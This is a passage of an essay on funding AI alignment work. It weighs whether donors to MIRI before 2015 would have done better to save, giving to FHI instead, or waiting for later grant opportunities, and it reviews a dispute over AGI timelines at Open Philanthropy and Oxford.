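Yudkowsky has called it a huge mistake not to spend more on alignment while the field was small, and thinks no amount of later money could repair the damage. In terms of the rule, he puts leverage in later years close to zero, which would mean no return on savings could justify waiting.

It is hard to see what more money would have bought the institute in 2011. When GiveWell asked that year whether substantially more funding would allow the institute to do more, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it. They mentioned nicer living and working space, and Michael Vassar's idea for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. A project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they had neither the theory nor the team for it.

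Readers argued about this in the comments on Karnofsky's critique the next year. One insisted that the institute's recent improvements could not have happened without its larger budget. Another replied that the improvements had come years after the money. Idle funds seemed to this second reader to have attracted a thief first and some talent only later, and the institute might lack competence more than money. The money MIRI saved in 2013 fits the second reader's view.

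A donor who gave to MIRI that year was therefore saving anyway, and leaving MIRI to decide how to spend the money later. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* describes how past donations led to papers on alignment, while more recent ones paid for governance work and a book for the general public.

But donors could have given to FHI instead of MIRI. FHI was short of unrestricted money in its early years and would have used an extra gift almost at once. By 2015 the shortage of projects had eased. The Future of Life Institute's grant competition drew nearly 300 applications and had money for 37.

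Money spent later also seems to have leverage well above zero. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025) describes categories of organisation that had access to only about a quarter of the available money. By its estimate, these organisations had to be 1.5 to 3 times as promising as others to get funded in one recent grant round. A donor who had saved until then could have looked among them for grants that were unusually good value.

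In his 2025 post, Yudkowsky blamed the funders' forecasts, arguing that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI too late and rated the danger too low, and that these beliefs determined how the money was used. His main example was a 2020 Open Philanthropy report whose median forecast was about thirty years away. One reader objected that the report was about something more extreme than AGI, namely software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster.

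MacAskill replied that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI within 10 to 20 years, though he said his own views at the time had been wrong. Ord's eight dates are good evidence that Yudkowsky was mistaken about Oxford. They are weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, because Yudkowsky had said in advance that he would count only dissenters who decided where substantial money went, and FHI's staff did not make such decisions.

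The arguments on both sides mostly concern the years after 2015, when money was easier to use. Before that, a donor lost very little by waiting a short time. In 2012, Karnofsky advised people to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. A donor who set aside $130,000 then and earned 5% a year would have had about $150,000 by 2015, roughly the price of one more project in the Future of Life Institute's competition. If the donor had given the money to MIRI in 2012 instead, MIRI might still have had much of it unspent in 2015.
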